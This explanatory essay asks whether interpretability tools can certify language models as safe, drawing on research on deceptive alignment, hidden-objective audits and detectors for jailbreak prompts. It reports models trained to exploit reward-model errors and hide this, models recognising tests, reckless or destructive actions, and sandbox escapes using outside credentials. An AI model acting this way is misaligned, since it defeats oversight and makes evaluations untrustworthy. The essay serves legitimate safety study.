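Understanding the network comes closer to being a requirement for safety when the system relies on a person to catch the network's mistakes. In such a system, a doctor who misreads a heatmap meant to explain the network's output raises the system's failure rate. But a trial can measure the combined failure rate of the doctor and the network. A manufacturer that names the doctor as the safeguard should have to show how many of the network's errors doctors catch when they see the explanation.

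## Can looking inside a large language model certify it as safe?

A network that reads retinal scans does a single task, so a tester can compare its answers with an ophthalmologist's, or outline the lesion that a heatmap should highlight. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, may draft a contract for one user and repair a database for the next. Nobody can mark in advance which part of every possible input should matter, so there are no human annotations against which to measure agreement.

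Language models may also have faults that testing doesn't reveal, whereas a camera network that relies on the pavement fails visibly once the pavement is missing. Some researchers worry that training could give a language model an aim its developers never intended, and the ability to recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Such a model, which they call deceptively aligned, would pass any test it recognised, so they hope to find the aim in its internal activity instead.

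### Examining the developer

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that safety standards include an evaluation of how well developers understand what sort of model they have and why training produced it. He worried that the industry would settle on behavioural tests and treat models that passed as safe, which would leave companies little reason to work on the problem of deceptive models. He also suspected that it might be harder to detect a deceptive model than to avoid producing one, because only detection has to work against a capable model that is trying to hide its deception.

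Hubinger would still use behavioural tests to measure capabilities, and he returned to the distinction between capabilities and good behaviour in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). If developers train a model specifically to do well at a task, training rewards every improvement, so the model can hardly hide its ability. But training doesn't push a model that only pretends to behave well to change, because it already receives full reward. The capability tests would also determine how well a model must be understood, with stricter requirements for more capable models.

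He conceded that nobody knew how to demonstrate understanding. He wanted a test that did not favour one research method and was demanding enough to catch dangerous faults, but he found problems with every candidate.

One was causal scrubbing, in which a researcher states which parts of a network produce a behaviour, then replaces the activity everywhere else with activity recorded on other inputs. If the behaviour survives, the explanation passes. But the explanation "every part matters" always passes, because it leaves nothing to replace. A reader commented on the proposal that Redwood Research, which developed the method, was trying to fix this by penalising large explanations and letting an adversary attack the behaviour through the parts declared irrelevant.

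Another was the auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and others look for it. Hubinger thought this useful for evaluating interpretability tools, but it does not show how well anyone understands the particular model awaiting release.

Developers could also predict how their model will behave in new situations, much as participants do in a simulatability test. Hubinger objected that a developer could predict well by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either model. The most important predictions may also be impossible to check. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that was far too hard to factor when Hubinger wrote, so no tester could have produced that input.

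In later comments he suggested two more possible rules. The first would let developers fix a fault only by removing training data, so they would need to know which data had caused it. He agreed that retraining a leading model for each such test would cost too much. The second would require developers to explain every failure after it happened. An authority could adopt this rule fairly easily because it resembles accident investigation, but it would protect people only while failures are small enough to recover from.

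### Detecting most problems by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), described a future "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself was more cautious, betting that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years.

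Nobody could certify that goal as worded, because it leaves open what counts as a problem and how often detection must succeed. Suppose that a trial consists of planting a new fault in a model and asking a team to find it. If "most" means more than half, five successes in a row would be enough for 95% confidence, since a method that works half the time would manage that with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If an authority wanted 95% of faults found, the formula for failure-free testing gives

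n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

or 59 successes in a row. Both numbers assume that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones, and it is difficult to see how anyone could check that.

Amodei did not want governments to require such scans yet, because it was unclear what a law should specify. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model.

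Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of October 2026 no longer includes the 2027 goal. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic had promised assessments of its models' behaviour that would draw on interpretability and would "validate the effectiveness" of its methods on intentionally misaligned models. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments and had contributed evidence to all its recent system cards, the reports it issues with new models. It also reported using misaligned models to challenge its own safety arguments, though less extensively than planned. It then retired the goal in its current form while it considers which goals are most effective. For certification, the shortfall in the exercises with misaligned models matters most, because those exercises are the ones that could reveal how often the methods miss a fault.

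### Two ways to find a concept

Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out whether the list contains a particular concept, such as harmful intent, a researcher can train a linear probe. The researcher collects prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, records the activations at one layer and fits one weight to each number. The probe then scores a new prompt by multiplying and adding:

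score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and training gives the probe the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and the constant b = −1. A prompt with activations 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8 scores 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.4. A positive score means "harmful", so the probe flags the prompt.

A probe can find only what somebody has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers developed it for language models because most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a characteristic pattern across many neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. The autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and tries to rebuild each list of activations from a few of them:

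a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

The strengths f are mostly zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error (the squared distance between the real list and the rebuilt one) and penalises using many directions at once.

Suppose there are two neurons with activations (1.9, 2.5) and three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the third direction alone at strength 3 gives (1.8, 2.4), so the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. One feature accounts for nearly all the activity, although both neurons are active. To name the feature, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common.

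Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized models. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating and one for music genres that express discontent. Researchers can also trace how features affect one another in chains called circuits. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which helps to produce the answer "Austin".

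### Scoring the features

Reconstruction error is easy to compute. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies judge sparse autoencoders by proxies such as this error or how much worse a model predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Neither measures whether a person can understand the features or do anything useful with them.

Another score tests descriptions of a model's features. One language model describes a feature in words, then uses that description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights can score about as well as trained ones.

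The usual average can mislead as well. Suppose that 9,900 rarely used features score 0.9 and 100 very common ones score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89. But if the common features account for 80% of the activity, the average weighted by use is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, recommend also reporting the weighted figure, because anyone examining a real prompt will mostly see the common features.

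Causal tests give stronger evidence. A researcher changes a feature and checks whether the output changes as the feature's description implies. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. If a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a researcher could suppress "Texas" and see whether the answer changes.

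Two benchmarks from 2025 standardize these tests. SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders on eight measures, including practical ones such as removing a model's knowledge of a topic. In its tests, better proxy scores did not reliably bring better practical results. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests whether methods can locate the circuit for a task and the place where a model stores a given variable. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons at locating variables. Both benchmarks rank methods, and neither provides a score at which a model becomes safe to release.

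Results can also be hard to repeat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists known problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change with the random numbers used to start training. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same procedure on the same model and get different features.

### Google DeepMind tries the simple method

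Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a task that matters for its own sake, detecting harmful requests to Google's open model Gemma 2. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Others only looked harmful, for instance because they asked the model for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request. A further 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks.

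A linear probe that could use every number in the layer coped better with unfamiliar prompts than a detector built on a few meaningful features, contrary to what the team expected. The probe scored 0.999 on these prompts, where the score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. A detector with one feature could not even fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

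The reconstruction left out some of the relevant information. A probe trained on activations rebuilt by the original autoencoder lost only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A reconstruction that looks nearly perfect in ordinary use may therefore omit what matters in unusual conditions, which is a problem for certifying a model by its features.

Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this and similar results elsewhere, but they did not dismiss the method. They had used a sparse autoencoder to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which meant a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected the data before training the probe, so the autoencoder contributed to the probe's success. They also note that other researchers found comparable flaws with simpler tools,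 and that a team at Anthropic found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting biological misuse.

The comparison may also be unfair to interpretability as a way of finding hidden aims. Harmful requests are easy to collect and label, but nobody can train a probe directly for an unknown aim, because nobody has examples of it. A certifier might still prefer the probe for faults that people can name, because its errors can be counted and a standard could set a limit on them, although even a reliable probe doesn't explain how the model works.

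### An audit with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked other teams to discover it. They first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the automatic graders that companies use in training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and to conceal this. The model also exploited errors that it had only read about, which suggested that it had a general aim of getting high scores from the grader instead of a set of separate habits.

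Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, as a customer can, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and talked with the model. Amodei says the interpretability tools were productive for some of these teams.

This is the best direct evidence that people can uncover a deliberately hidden aim, but it is limited as a measurement. A method that finds such aims only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three attempts about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), and all three attempts were on the same model. The teams with access to the weights could also search the documents that had planted the aim, so the experiment shows the value of access more clearly than the value of interpretability. They had every reason to keep looking,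 because their task was to work out what was wrong with the model. An authority would also need to know how often auditors report a hidden aim in a model that has none.

A trial comparing teams with and without the interpretability tools, on a mix of sound and altered models, would be more informative and would answer part of Hubinger's objection to auditing games. If auditors find 90% of planted aims in many models closely related to the one awaiting release, their verdict on that model deserves more weight, but the trial still would not measure how well they understand it.

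### More than one circuit

A circuit that accounts for a behaviour may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit.

They also tried the reverse order, starting with an algorithm and looking for a part of the network that carries it out. They tested each match by copying an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another, then checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. More than one algorithm passed perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the network equally well.

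Two different algorithms can give the same answers. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two light switches is on. It could check whether at least one is on and then rule out the case in which both are. Or it could check for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either. Both procedures give the same answer for all four settings, so nobody can tell from the answers alone which one the network uses. Méloux and colleagues found that even tests on the inside of a network did not always identify which algorithm it was using.

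For some purposes this is harmless. If two accounts predict the same output for every input, an engineer can use either, and a proof of a model's accuracy, like those for small transformers, holds whichever account inspired it. It is dangerous when the accounts agree only on the inputs examined so far. "The model answers honestly" and "the model answers honestly when people can check" fit the same evidence if every test question has a checkable answer. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers have to find inputs on which they differ, and with a language model they may not know where to look.

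### What finding nothing is worth

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. His personal essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. Interpretability tools make errors and miss features, nobody has a correct answer to check them against, and models seem to contain a long tail of untidy rules of thumb beside their cleaner mechanisms. He is more hopeful about finding evidence that a model is deceptive than about showing that it is not.

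How much a negative finding should reassure people depends on how often the audit would have detected a hidden aim. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model has such an aim, and d the chance that the audit detects it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a negative finding is

p(1 − d) / ( p(1 − d) + 1 − p )

For p = 10% and d = 60%, this is 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4%. For d = 95%, it is about 0.6%. Without a trustworthy value for d, we can't tell how much an audit that finds nothing should reassure us, and the only obvious way to get that value is through experiments with planted aims.

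People sometimes propose, as a substitute, measuring the share of the model that researchers have explained. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most 3% of the total. One researcher commenting on Nanda's essay knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20 to 50% of the small piece of a model it was meant to explain. These percentages measure different things, and neither shows whether the unexplained part is harmless. Nanda asks whether explaining 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough, and nobody has an answer.

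To get around this problem, another commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception it contained. The reply was that the "understood" part might still carry unwanted information, for example in the exact strengths of features whose descriptions are slightly wrong. Even if each part made sense separately, the parts might behave unexpectedly together.

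Nanda still sees value in looking inside models, because behavioural tests have deep flaws of their own and a second imperfect method helps if it fails in different cases. If tests miss 20% of dangerous models, internal inspection misses 50%, and the failures are independent, using both would miss 10%. If inspection also misses every model that the tests miss, using both would still miss 20%. He also expects interpretability to be good at suggesting explanations for strange behaviour, which people can then check by other means.

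*Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves open whether current interpretability methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. This is weaker than Amodei's hope for a reliable scan, but it still allows for using interpretability now as one source of evidence.

### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic already uses interpretability in this way. In April 2026 it issued a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial summary of the card, reports that researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and found features for concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b* of the same summary reports that software sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a worrying feature's activity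 was above the 99th percentile. This cut-off selects transcripts for review. If the percentile is calculated from those same sampled transcripts, the number above it will be the same whether or not the model is safe.

Interpretability researchers also took part in an early decision about the model. According to *claude mythos preview*, another unofficial summary, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a group from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments.

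Anthropic reports in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. A behavioural test could have recorded the actions but could not easily have distinguished them from innocent mistakes. Anthropic released the model and disclosed the finding.

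In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The change was due to a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything found inside the model. The card uses its analysis of the model's internals as a check on the other tests, in a chapter on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

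Anthropic's roadmap contains no interpretability result that a model must achieve before release. The safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 define their main thresholds by dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, rather than by how well anyone understands the model. Even capability thresholds can be hard to define. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that readers cannot tell which biological or hacking results would have changed the company's conclusions. A threshold for evidence from inside the model would be even harder to define because researchers do not agree on the unit.

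Looking inside a model could be most useful when its test results are hard to interpret, as they are for the November models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But the new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The improvement could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

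A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its written output. *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that internal analysis of the model found signs of this suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Nanda suggests using interpretability to change whether a model treats a situation as a test. Researchers could suppress the features linked to suspicion, run the sandbox scenarios again and compare the results with those from an equally large but irrelevant change to the model's activity. If the escape rate rose from 3% to 15% only when they suppressed the suspicion, the original 3% would be poor evidence about real use. If it stayed near 3%, an assessor would have better reason to rely on that figure, but it would not be proof, because the features might not capture every sign of suspicion.
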